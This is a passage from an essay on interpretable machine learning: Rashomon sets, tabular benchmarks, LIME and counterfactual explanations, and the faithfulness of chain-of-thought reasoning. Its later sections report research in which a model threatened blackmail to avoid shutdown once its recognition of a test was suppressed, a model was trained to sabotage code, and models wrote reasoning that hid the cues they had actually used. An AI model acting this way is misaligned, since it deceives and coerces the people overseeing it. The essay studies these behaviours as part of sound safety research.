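Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect accurate simple models. The statistician Leo Breiman noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four characters describe the same crimes differently. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all the models whose error on the training data is within a small margin of the best:

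R(θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

Here F is the collection of models under consideration, L(f) is the error of model f on the training data, f* is the model with the lowest error, and θ is the margin.

Suppose a bank adds points for income and subtracts points for debt, and only needs to choose the two weights. Whole numbers are easy for staff to work with, so a pair of weights counts as simple if both are whole. The best pair, 3.4 and 6.6, makes 200 mistakes on 1,000 past loans. With a margin of 0.01, the Rashomon set contains every pair whose error rate is within 0.01 of the best, which means at most 210 mistakes.

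Each pair of weights is a point on a sheet of graph paper, and the simple pairs are the points where the lines cross. If mistakes increase quickly as the weights move away from the best pair, the Rashomon set might be a circle around it with a radius of 0.3. The nearest crossing, (3, 7), is about 0.57 away, so the set contains no simple model. If mistakes increase slowly, the circle might have a radius of 0.8 and contain three crossings, (3, 7), (3, 6) and (4, 7). A circle with a radius of at least 0.71 contains a crossing wherever its centre is, because no point on the paper is further than 0.71 from a crossing.

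The same reasoning applies to models with many more weights. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) puts a minimum on the number of simple models in the set. If four non-overlapping circles fit inside the set, and each is large enough that it must contain a simple model, then the set contains at least four simple models.

But this argument assumes that every complex model has a simple one close to it. No short list of rules about pixels comes close to a network that recognises cats, so thousands of networks could do the task well even though no such list can. The argument therefore gives the bank a reason to look for an accurate points sheet, but doesn't guarantee that it will find one.

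In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) limits her claim to "noisy" problems, where the same inputs can lead to different outcomes. Two applicants with identical files may behave differently because one later loses her job. No model can predict this from the files, so the best possible model still makes many mistakes, and many other models do nearly as well. By contrast, a photograph of a chair always shows a chair, and a more complex model can keep getting closer to perfect accuracy.

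An easy way to guess whether the Rashomon set is large, recommended in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), is to train several very different kinds of model and see whether they perform about equally well. Results in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) fit this pattern. On eight medical datasets, the scores of XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, and TabPFN-3, a large neural network, never differ by more than 0.033. But these are only two kinds of model, and both are black boxes, so someone would still have to build a simple model and test whether it is as accurate.

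A large Rashomon set also limits what the applicant learns from a points sheet. Two sheets that each misjudge 20% of applicants could disagree about up to 40% of them. She might be refused under the bank's sheet and accepted under another that is just as accurate. The sheet would show her how the bank decided, but the bank could not claim that the data required that decision. Rudin sees having several good models as an advantage, since experts can choose the one that makes most sense to them.

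### When a trade-off should appear

Insisting on interpretability can improve accuracy, even though a collection of models that includes both networks and points sheets must contain a model at least as accurate as the best sheet. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) explain why in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, a mathematical analysis that does not compare models on real data.

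A model's error can be divided into two parts. Approximation error is the error of the best model in the collection that training can choose from. Estimation error is how much worse the trained model is than that best model. Restricting the collection to interpretable models cannot lower approximation error and may raise it, but it may lower estimation error, because a smaller collection offers fewer ways to mistake chance patterns in the data for real ones.

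Suppose the best possible network misjudges 15% of applicants and the best possible points sheet 17%. With records of only 500 past loans, training might produce a network six percentage points worse than the best and a sheet two percentage points worse, so the network would misjudge 21% and the sheet 19%. With records of a million loans, training might come very close to the best of each, so the network would misjudge about 15% and the sheet about 17%. A small lender and a large one could therefore correctly reach opposite conclusions about which model is more accurate for the same kind of loan.

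*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that, in practice, deep networks generally do best where data are plentiful, while additive models remain competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets.

### Recent results on tables

Simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones, according to an older finding by the statistician David Hand cited in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020). The remaining gap can still matter. If guessing misjudges 40% of applicants and a complex model cuts this to 20%, a simple model that achieves 90% of the improvement misjudges 22%, which is 200 more mistakes than the complex model for every 10,000 applicants.

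More recently, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) evaluated a new generation of additive models in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, call the results strong evidence against the trade-off. Their own study compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets but included no black boxes, so it cannot show how much accuracy, if any, is lost by choosing an interpretable model. When the task was to sort cases into two classes, such as borrowers who will repay and those who won't, no method was consistently best, and the properties of a dataset gave little help in predicting which would be. A bank should therefore try several interpretable methods before concluding that it needs a neural network.

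The newest large comparison is less favourable to Rudin. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) selected 51 datasets from more than 1,000 and set up a public leaderboard that ranks models by Elo rating. A model rated 400 points above another should beat it on about 91% of datasets. The leaderboard includes the explainable boosting machine, an additive model much like the one Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia.

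*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a recent version of the leaderboard with 99 entries. The explainable boosting machine's best score is 1,254. LightGBM, a black box that combines many decision trees, scores 1,411 and should beat it on about 71% of datasets. The top entry, a tabular foundation model, scores 1,957 and should beat it on about 98%. This model is a large network already trained on a great many other tables, and it needs only examples from the new one. The explainable boosting machine does far better than linear models, which score at most 988. This supports Rudin's complaint that people who see a trade-off often have only the crudest simple models in mind.

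Elo ratings count wins but don't measure their size. A model that misjudged 10.0% of cases in every dataset would always beat one that misjudged 10.1%, though few patients or borrowers would notice the difference. Other studies give some idea of the gap's size. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box has an area under the ROC curve of 0.917 and an additive model 0.900, so the black box correctly ranks 17 more pairs of cases in every 1,000. *TabTune* (2025), which presents software for using tabular foundation models, puts those models' typical advantage over combined decision trees at two to four percentage points of accuracy. The explainable boosting machine tends to do slightly worse than those trees, so a bank that insisted on using one might lose a few percentage points of accuracy.

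Developers of new methods have an interest in how comparisons turn out. Rudin warned in 2018 that researchers tend to tune their own models carefully and their rivals' badly, and to leave out data on which their own do poorly. This applies to builders of interpretable models too. *XNNTab* (2025) reports that its interpretable neural network for tables matches black boxes on some datasets and falls slightly behind on others, but others need to test this result before anyone relies on it. The concern applies less to the leaderboard, because Erickson and colleagues gave most models the same number of settings to try and took the settings for the explainable boosting machine from its developers.

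The leaderboard is also hard to reconcile with Rudin's 2025 claim that complex networks cannot do much better on noisy problems. Erickson and colleagues left out data generated by a fixed formula, so most of their 51 problems are probably noisy in her sense. The gains may be too small to matter in most of them, but then she should claim that the trade-off is usually small, not that there is none.

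Her better reply is that a leaderboard holds the data fixed. In New York she worked on predicting fires and explosions in manholes from old cable records and notes typed by dispatchers. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. But power engineers could read the simple models, and their comments helped the team correct the data and drop false assumptions, which improved the predictions by much more. An additive model that scores two points lower on the leaderboard could likewise end up more accurate in a hospital where doctors read it and help correct the data. That depends on having such experts and listening to them. A team could also find some of these errors by checking the data directly.

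Researchers therefore still disagree. *Improving Explanations* (2026) calls the existence of the trade-off "contentious in the literature", partly because nobody has an objective measure of interpretability. *The dual quest for interpretability and performance in credit scoring* (2025) says that lenders face a trade-off, because combined decision trees predict better than logistic regression while regulators require specific reasons for refusals. That comparison is inconclusive, because an additive model might also predict better than logistic regression and still supply the reasons. For tabular data, the evidence as a whole suggests that interpretable models often lose almost no accuracy and sometimes lose a few percentage points. The bank can measure the difference in its own case by building both models.

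### Images and language

Rudin accepts that very complex networks dominate work on images and language, but she has tried to make image models easier to follow. She describes networks with an added layer that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. Such a network might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training pictures. The network uses these comparisons in reaching its answer, and she reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ones they were built from.

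This gain is real but limited. A birdwatcher can see which throats the network compared, but not how its earlier layers measured the resemblance. The display might look the same if the network had matched two photographs because of the light. A doctor who used such a network to read scans would know where to look for a mistake but couldn't follow the whole calculation.

None of the interpretable models in Rudin's 2018 paper can hold a conversation or write a computer program. If an institution wants a general-purpose system and has no interpretable alternative, it has to accept the black box or give up those abilities entirely, rather than just tolerate a few extra mistakes. However, many high-stakes decisions don't need those abilities. For example, a bank can use a language model to draft its letters and a points sheet to decide who gets a loan.

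### Simple models that people cannot follow

The comparisons also assume that certain types of model are interpretable, but Lipton pointed out that a large enough model of any type is hard to follow. Billa and colleagues know of no objective way to compare how well people understand different kinds of model, so they use stand-ins such as the number of terms in a formula or the size of a decision tree. *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* (2023) calls transparency "necessary but insufficient for comprehensibility" in its subtitle. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) adds that even fairly simple additive models are hard to interpret when there are more than two possible outcomes.

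So some of the accuracy in these comparisons may come from models that few people could follow. If the bank replaced an additive model with 300 graphs with one that used only the ten most useful, it might lose accuracy, and the comparison did not measure that loss. Rudin's own standard is stricter, since she wants models that fit on an index card or a sheet of paper. Her examples are more impressive for that reason, but the leaderboard is a poor guide to whether models that meet her standard are as accurate as black boxes.

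She also points out that a person may not need to follow the whole model. Suppose a bank refuses anyone who meets at least one of 200 conditions, such as having a short credit history and a previous bad debt. The full list would fill several pages, but the bank could give our applicant a complete and accurate reason for her refusal by showing her one condition she met. She could then check her file for a mistake. The reason would be less useful for planning how to get approved, because she might meet other conditions too.

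## Are explanations of black boxes true of the model?

When the bank uses the points sheet, the reason it gives our applicant comes from the model that refused her, but when it uses the neural network, the reason has to come from a separate method and may be false. If the bank's letter gives her debts as the reason when the network counted her postcode, she understands the decision no better than before. She may also pay off a card without improving her chances, or never complain about the postcode. Nearly every argument for explaining black boxes therefore assumes that the explanations are true, or close enough to true for the purpose.

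### Two methods applied to a loan

One influential method, LIME, approximates a black box near a single case with a simple linear formula. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher 2022) describes how LIME would work on a refused loan application.

Suppose our applicant earns £30,000, owes £12,000 and has made two late payments. The network puts her chance of repaying at 70%, and the bank refuses anyone below 75%. The bank's engineers make 1,000 altered copies of her application, some with a little more income, some with less debt or one late payment fewer. They run every copy through the network and record its estimates. Then they fit a linear formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies that differ least from her real application. The formula might be:

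estimate = 70 + 0.4 × (extra income) − 1 × (extra debt) − 3 × (extra late payments)

The estimate is a percentage, "extra" means more than she has now, and income and debt are in thousands of pounds. The engineers can turn the formula into a bar chart that shows which items mattered most. The formula implies that paying off £5,000 would raise her estimate to 75%, while one fewer late payment would raise it only to 73%.

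LIME needs only the network's outputs, not access to its inner workings, so the engineers can use it on any model. But the formula can be wrong about applications unlike the copies that most influenced it. Suppose lower debt stops improving the network's output once a borrower owes less than £9,000. If the most heavily weighted copies all had debts close to hers, the formula will not reflect this. She pays off £5,000, and the bank refuses her again at 73%.

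A counterfactual explanation would instead show her a change that would have reversed the decision. The engineers first decide how to measure the distance between two applications, perhaps by treating £1,000 of debt as equivalent to £2,000 of income. They leave out late payments, since she cannot change her past. Then they search for the application nearest to hers that the network would approve. If the formula is right about income, that application has debts of £9,000 and an income of £35,000.

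The engineers can check this explanation by running the altered application through the network. If the network approves it, the explanation is true of the current network. But the explanation covers only one altered application and doesn't show how the network weighs debt against income for anyone else. Fleisher notes that Mittelstadt and colleagues doubt that most post-hoc methods provide understanding but make an exception for counterfactuals. That exception seems reasonable if the applicant only wants to know what would have got her this loan.

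### Rudin's dilemma

Fidelity is how well an explanation matches what the black box does. Engineers often measure it by how often a simple explanatory model gives the same output as the black box. If the two agree on 9,000 of 10,000 applications, the fidelity is 90%.

Rudin argues that explanations of this kind "must be wrong". If the simple model always agreed with the black box, the bank could use the simple model and discard the black box. If the two agree on 90% of the 10,000 cases, the simple model misdescribes the black box on the other 1,000. She concludes that if people cannot know whether an explanation is correct, they cannot know whether to trust either the explanation or the black box.

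The first half of the dilemma is a problem for a simple model that imitates the network for every applicant. It is less of a problem for LIME, whose formula only has to fit applications similar to one person's. Even if the formula matched the network perfectly for those applications, it could be useless for the next applicant, so the bank would still need the network. The second half is also less of a problem than it seems, because the bank has both outputs for each applicant and can withhold the explanations in the 1,000 cases where they differ.

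The other 9,000 cases are more worrying, because two models can give the same output for different reasons. Rudin's example is an analysis of COMPAS by the news organisation ProPublica. ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, with race as one of the inputs, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. A model that uses race would then often predict COMPAS's scores correctly but misrepresent how COMPAS calculates them.

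The same could happen at the bank. Suppose the network refuses everyone whose oldest account is less than two years old. Of 10,000 applicants, 1,500 have only accounts this new, and 1,400 of them are under 25. Another 200 applicants under 25 have older accounts. A model with the single rule "refuse anyone under 25" would agree with the network on 9,700 applicants, for a measured fidelity of 97%. It would also give 1,400 people a false reason for their refusal. A 23-year-old whose account is 22 months old might wait two years to reapply when two months would have been enough.

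Engineers could catch this mistake by changing the 23-year-old's age on the form, but not her account, and seeing that the estimate stays the same. LIME's altered copies serve a similar purpose. ProPublica had to work from the scores of real defendants, among whom age, criminal history and race vary together. Rudin's objection is therefore stronger against explanations fitted to existing records than against those that come from experiments on the model.

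An explanation can also be accurate but leave out too much. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that most affected a network's answer. Rudin gives an example in which the maps for the answers "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same for one photograph. They show which parts of the photograph mattered but not why those parts favoured one answer. She adds that researchers usually publish only the map for the correct answer, making it look more informative than it is. She would rather call such outputs "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

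But even a thin explanation can expose a serious fault. Fleisher describes a classifier that reliably distinguished wolves from huskies in photographs. LIME showed that it was relying on snow in the background, because the wolves in its training photographs were standing in snow. That was enough to see that the classifier would fail on a wolf in a green field, without knowing how the network processed snow.

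### False models that still help

Some critics go further than Rudin and say that post-hoc explanations give people only an illusion of understanding. Fleisher quotes Babic and colleagues, who call the apparent advantage of these explanations "fool's gold". In his reconstruction, the objection is that the explanatory model computes something different from the black box and sometimes gives different outputs, so it probably provides no significant understanding. Fleisher accepts that post-hoc explanations have both faults, but denies that this stops them from providing understanding.

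His reason is that scientists constantly learn from models they know to be false. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure and volume to its quantity and temperature. It assumes that the molecules do not attract each other, although they do. Yet a student who learns it can understand why a sealed can may burst in a fire. Biologists use a game in which animals do better over time by returning favours to explain why vampire bats feed hungry neighbours. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods idealisations.

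On Fleisher's account, people understand why something happened if they grasp and can use information about the causal patterns behind it. Idealisation can help them do this. In our applicant's case, LIME replaces a calculation nobody can follow with one she could do on paper. If LIME gives the age of her accounts a weight of zero, she learns that small changes to it would make no important difference, even though the network uses it. LIME also ignores large changes, such as a tripled income, which she probably couldn't make. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, likewise replies to Rudin that science has never required strict fidelity to the truth.

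But physicists know roughly when the gas law fails, and they have a more accurate equation to compare it with. The applicant doesn't know when her formula fails. If it wrongly implies that paying off £5,000 will get her the loan, it misleads her, even if we call the error an idealisation. The gas law is arguably useful because of its true part, that pressure rises with temperature when volume is fixed, while the false part only makes the calculations easier. By that standard, an explanation of her refusal can be wrong about the shape of the network's response, but it must be right about which factors made a difference and in which direction.

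Fleisher himself sets a stricter condition for when a bank owes an applicant a justification. If the bank tells her it refused her because her income was too low, her income must have caused the refusal. Otherwise, the bank has not respected her right to an explanation. The under-25 rule fails this condition for all 1,400 people, even though it is simple and usually predicts the outcome correctly.

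He also admits that many current explanations may not be good models of their black boxes. LIME and a rival method called SHAP often disagree about which features mattered most to the same decision, and people can deliberately build models that fool some of these methods. He concludes only that nothing in principle prevents post-hoc explanations from giving understanding, so the bank still has to check whether the one it is about to send does.

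### Putting explanations to the test

In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig (2025) argue that explanations of black-box models should meet the same standard as scientific explanations. They should make predictions that could turn out false and that distinguish them from rival explanations, not just be plausible. The naval surgeon James Lind showed that lemons cured scurvy, but for more than a century nobody could explain why the cure sometimes failed. West Indian limes and boiled juice worked badly, which counted against the idea that any citrus juice would do. Once scientists identified vitamin C, they could explain the failures and improve the treatment.

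Boge and Mosig borrow a measure of how well a hypothesis H explains new evidence E, given what people already know:

power = [P(H | E) − P(H | not E)] / [P(H | E) + P(H | not E)]

P(H | E) is the probability of H if the evidence E is observed. The measure runs from −1, when H perfectly explains the absence of E, to 1, when H perfectly explains E. A good test of two rival hypotheses uses evidence whose presence one explains well and whose absence the other explains well.

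Suppose the bank's records leave it equally likely that the network uses the age of the 23-year-old's account and that it uses her own age. The engineers change her account's age from 22 months to 30 and change nothing else. They think her estimate has a 95% chance of rising if the network uses account age, and a 5% chance if it uses her own age. A rise would make the account-age hypothesis 95% likely, and no rise would make it 5% likely. The hypothesis's power to explain a rise is therefore (0.95 − 0.05) / (0.95 + 0.05), or 0.9. The bank could run such a test on every letter in seconds.

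In science, the tests take more work. Boge and Mosig describe a network that Schuhmacher and colleagues trained to recognise images of tissue containing tumours. A map of the pixels that mattered most suggested that the network had found the cancerous regions, but the network might just have reacted to bright pixels. The researchers compared the map with the same tissue after staining, which shows where the tumours are, and the results were consistent with the network having found the tumours. This is evidence against the brightness explanation only to the extent that the tumours were not also the brightest parts of the image.

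In a second case, from drug research, Feldmann and colleagues trained models to predict whether a compound acts on one target in the body or two. They explained the predictions with Shapley values, which measure how much a feature changes a prediction, averaged over many combinations of the other features. In several compounds, the important atoms formed a caffeine structure. The models also wrongly predicted two targets for almost all of the few single-target compounds in the data that contained caffeine. We would expect these errors if the models relied on caffeine, so they are good evidence that the explanation was true of the models.

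The researchers also found an earlier study of different molecules in which compounds containing caffeine acted on two targets. Boge and Mosig are mainly interested in this result because they want to use explanations of models to learn about the world. But the result doesn't show what the models relied on, because caffeine could have had this effect in the body even if the models had relied on something else.

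Agreement with what experts already believe is even weaker evidence. Another network predicts whether a tumour has a genetic feature that affects treatment, and its maps highlight mucus-rich regions, which doctors already connect with that feature. Boge and Mosig point out that the researchers used this knowledge to interpret the maps, so the match cannot also test the interpretation. The risk of accepting a false explanation is greater for a bank, because almost any letter that mentions debt will sound plausible.

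### What language models write about their own reasoning

People can ask a language model for its reasons and get an answer in ordinary sentences, without using a separate explanation method. Many recent models, called reasoning models, also write out their working, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This text looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. It can also affect the answer, whereas a LIME formula has no influence on the network.

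Researchers have found that a model's chain of thought can be misleading about how the model reached its answer. As *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) recounts, Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models could write a chain of thought that justified an answer they had taken from a superficial cue in the question. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them, and found that models could still reach the correct answer, so in those cases the written reasoning did not determine the result.

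Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested whether newer models mention cues that influence their answers. The test adds a cue to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model then switches to B, the researchers check whether its text describes the cue's influence. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did so 59% of the time, against 7% for a DeepSeek model not trained for reasoning. A reader of R1's working would still have missed the cue's influence in about four cases out of ten. Anthropic ran similar tests in 2025 and found that its own Claude reasoning model usually failed to mention the cues it had used.

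How often a model acknowledges a hint depends heavily on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports a study by Cornish and Rogers in which R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. With equal numbers of each, the overall rate would have been about 48%, far from the rate for either kind. A bank whose language model acknowledged one influence could not assume that it would also acknowledge the influence of an applicant's surname.

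*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for inconsistencies in answers to ordinary questions instead of using planted hints, which could be criticised as artificial. Suppose a bank asks a model whether applicant A is a safer borrower than applicant B and then, separately, whether B is safer than A. If the model answers yes both times, citing income in one answer and payment history in the other, at least one of its arguments is probably a rationalisation. Reasoning models did better than other models on such questions but still gave some unfaithful explanations.

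Written reasoning can be useful for supervision even if it is incomplete, as long as it reveals what a supervisor needs to know, a property researchers call monitorability. *Lie to Me* cites work showing that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because it leaves out key factors. The same work found that monitorability varies sharply between model families, so a supervisor who can rely on one family's written reasoning cannot assume the same of another's.

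All these tests compare one piece of a model's text with another, or with its answers. They can show that an explanation is false, but a consistent explanation might still be false. To find out whether it is, researchers have to look at what happens inside the model.

### Looking inside the model

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines the internal steps by which a Claude model added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding the units and carrying the one. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from human-written text but had to develop its own way of doing it.

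The explanation describes a correct way to add, and the answer is right, so nobody could have detected the mismatch from the text. In other cases the model's account was accurate. When it worked out the square root of 0.64, researchers found that it had computed the square root of 64, as its written steps stated. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, its written steps sometimes included a calculation of which they found no trace. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint and made up steps that led to that answer.

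Researchers can test their account of a model's steps by intervening on the model. This gives some reason to believe their account over the model's own, even though the tools for tracing those steps also need checking, which seems to raise Durán and Jongsma's regress again. When the model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas, researchers find an internal pattern that seems to represent Texas. If they replace it with the pattern for California, the answer changes from Austin to Sacramento. We would not expect this change if the model had memorised the answer.

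Anthropic said in 2025 that the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation even on short prompts, that some of the steps it found might be artefacts of the tools, and that people needed a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a method that gives quicker, rougher readings. At each layer, or stage of processing, the model's state is a long list of numbers. The researchers measured how small changes to this list affect the final layer, which determines the next word:

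J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(layer, t)

Here h(layer, t) is the model's state at some layer at word t, and h(final, t′) is its state at the final layer at the same word or a later one. Averaging over 1,000 texts picks out what a state tends to make the model output in general, rather than in one particular context. Multiplying a state by J and converting the result into scores produces a ranked list of words. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens.

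The words the lens shows often appear nowhere in the model's input or output. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, gives the example of a model completing the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" partway through, and the model answered 8. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", it answered 6. So the word was part of how the model reached its answer, not just a sign of it.

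Only some of the model's processing works like this. The patterns the lens picks out make up less than a tenth of the internal activity. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model read a Spanish passage, it named the language as French but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The model was evidently using information about the language in two ways, and the swap affected only one.

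This may help explain the false account of addition. If a model can report only the reasoning that passes through this small set of patterns, its explanations could be accurate for that reasoning and invented for the rest. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues compare the arithmetic case to the experiments in which people justified choosing a face they had not chosen, but say the parallel needs more evidence (*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026).

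It also means that when a concept is missing from the lens's readings, that is only weak evidence that the model isn't using it. Suppose a bank used a language model to judge loan applications, and the lens never showed a word connected with ethnicity. The model might still respond to surnames automatically, in the way it continued the Spanish passage. The bank would learn more by changing the surnames and seeing whether the decisions changed. The lens also only detects concepts that correspond to a single unit of the model's vocabulary, usually a word or part of one, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

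Its most useful results concern things that do not appear in a model's text. In one staged test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and found out that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It never resorted to blackmail. The lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything, and when researchers suppressed such patterns, the model threatened blackmail in some runs. Its good behaviour apparently depended in part on recognising the test. Suppressing the patterns could also have disturbed the model in other ways, so the result does not show how it would behave in a real office.

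### Whether the research can succeed

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a 2025 essay that this kind of research is urgent because developers will otherwise deploy very powerful systems without knowing how they work. He hoped that by 2027 it would reliably detect most problems in a model. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued the same year that years of attempts to explain models by their smallest parts had produced little of practical use, and that systems this complex may not reduce to mechanisms a person can grasp. They preferred to start from large-scale patterns in what a model represents.

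Their point about complexity resembles Rudin's dilemma. A complete description of a large model would be about as hard to follow as the model itself, so any description people can use must leave most of the detail out. But Amodei's goal doesn't require a complete description. A doctor can find a tumour on a scan without understanding the whole body, and a tester might find signs of deception without knowing how the model writes grammatical sentences.

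The results from 2026 partly support both sides. Researchers have used the Jacobian lens to find concealed reasoning in large models, and interventions have confirmed some of its readings, which is more than Hendrycks and Hiscott's criticism suggested. But the lens picks up broad patterns rather than individual circuits, so it is closer to the approach they recommended. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic studying its own models, although Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, has independently replicated some of the findings on another model.

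The fairest tests are those in which researchers already know the truth about the model. In one, they used a model that wrote subtly sabotaged code because of how colleagues had trained it. Its responses to ordinary coding requests looked unremarkable, but the lens showed the words "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud" at the start of them. The lens showed no such words in an unmodified model. A planted fault may be easier to find than one that develops by itself, because the researchers know which words to look for. If the lens had shown only unfamiliar or harmless-looking words, they might have missed a real fault.

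## Do explanations improve people's decisions?

An explanation with perfect fidelity is no practical help to a bank if its loan officers decide no better with it. Those who want interpretability for its results say they care about final decisions, so their case depends partly on what people do with explanations. In the usual experiment, participants answer questions with advice from a model, and the researchers know the correct answers. Participants over-rely on the model when they accept wrong advice, and under-rely on it when they reject right advice. An explanation that just makes people follow more advice will reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance. To reduce one without increasing the other, it has to help people tell right advice from wrong.

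### Advice without explanations

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked 1,994 online workers to predict the outcomes of 40 speed dates. For each date, participants read about the two people, guessed whether one wanted to see the other again, saw a model's prediction, and could then change their guess. The researchers told some participants that the model was right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time, and told others nothing about its accuracy. Everyone saw the same predictions, so only the stated accuracy could explain a difference between the groups.

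People followed the model more when they thought it was more accurate. This effect shrank after they learned, halfway through, that the model had got 80% of the first 20 dates right. In another experiment the model got only 55% of them right, and the accuracy participants had first been told then made almost no difference. According to Buijsman, participants agreed with the model 81% of the time if they had heard it was 95% accurate, and 75% if they had heard it was 60% accurate. So accuracy figures do affect how people respond to a model, but not by much, and people cannot tell from a single figure which predictions are wrong.

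In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge which of 44 job applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. The applicants' details came from an international survey that had tested their mathematics. One group of recruiters had no AI. The others had an AI assistant that was right about 75%, 85% or nearly 100% of the time, and they knew roughly how accurate it was. Dell'Acqua reports that recruiters did better with the 75% assistant than with the 85% one because the better assistant made them careless.

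Buijsman cites this as evidence that a more accurate system can lead to worse decisions, but the original tables support a weaker claim. Recruiters without AI judged 72.3% of applicants correctly. The 75% assistant raised this by about 3.1 percentage points and the 85% assistant by about 2.1. If the two assistants were equally helpful, a gap at least this large between them would appear about half the time. The gap is clearer on a second measure that also accounts for the recruiters' confidence, but it is still of borderline statistical significance.

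The evidence about effort is stronger. Recruiters spent about 20 seconds on each application without AI, 30 seconds with the 75% assistant and 19 seconds with the 85% assistant. Buijsman adds that recruiters with the 85% assistant clicked on fewer parts of each application, but that difference was not significant.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws a different lesson from the same figures. Recruiters with the 85% assistant were right about 74% of the time, so the employer would have made better choices by following the assistant alone. The recruiters misjudged about 26 of every 100 applicants. At most 15 of those mistakes could have come from accepting wrong advice, so at least 11 came from rejecting correct advice. Even recruiters who knew that their assistant was almost never wrong followed it only about 85% of the time. Collins also notes that the instructions described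 the 85% assistant more favourably than the 75% one, so the wording could have caused some of the difference.

The study still supports Buijsman's point that an accurate model does not automatically make people's decisions accurate. But London could reply that the remedy is to give people less say, at least in simple prediction tasks. People also over-rely on AI in some settings. Buijsman describes a financial game in which players followed advice because they knew it came from an AI, even when it contradicted both their own judgement and the information they had.

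### Highlighted words in hotel reviews

Many experiments on explanations use a collection of hotel reviews, half from real guests and half from paid writers who had seen only the hotel's name and website. According to *Dissenting Explanations* (2023), people working alone correctly classify at most 62% of the reviews as real or fake, compared with about 87% for a simple model.

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues gave each of 199 people 16 such reviews. Participants first decided alone whether a review was fake, then saw a model's prediction and could change their answer. About half also saw a LIME explanation, which highlighted the words that most influenced the prediction.

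Buijsman uses the group without explanations to show that people ignore good advice, but the researchers had picked the reviews so that the model would be right about exactly half of those that participants saw. The 86% accuracy he cites is the model's accuracy in general. Following its advice every time would have given participants a score of 50%, and by his figures they were right 55.5% of the time without advice and 53.9% with it. He also says that they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements, but that figure covers only the disagreements in which they were right and the model was wrong.

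The full results show how often participants switched to the model's answer when they had first disagreed with it:

| | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 29.6% | 28.1% |
| With explanations | 38.9% | 30.6% |

Participants who saw no explanations hardly distinguished right advice from wrong. Those who saw explanations switched to right answers more often, and to wrong answers about as often. This counts slightly in favour of explanations, but the rise in switches to right answers, from 29.6% to 38.9%, was only just statistically significant, and the two groups' final accuracy (56.3% with explanations, 53.9% without) did not differ significantly.

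The highlights may have taught people about fake reviews rather than about the model. Someone who sees the name of the city highlighted in several fake reviews might start looking for it. In an experiment with 100 participants, *Towards Effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Bartos and colleagues, 2023) found that this kind of learning was related to appropriate reliance. If that is how the highlights helped, a short lesson on fake reviews might have worked just as well.

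A plain accuracy figure might also help people more than highlighted words do. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyses a hotel-review experiment by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan. Information about the model's accuracy did more than highlighted words to help participants judge when to follow the model.

### Experiments with little or no benefit

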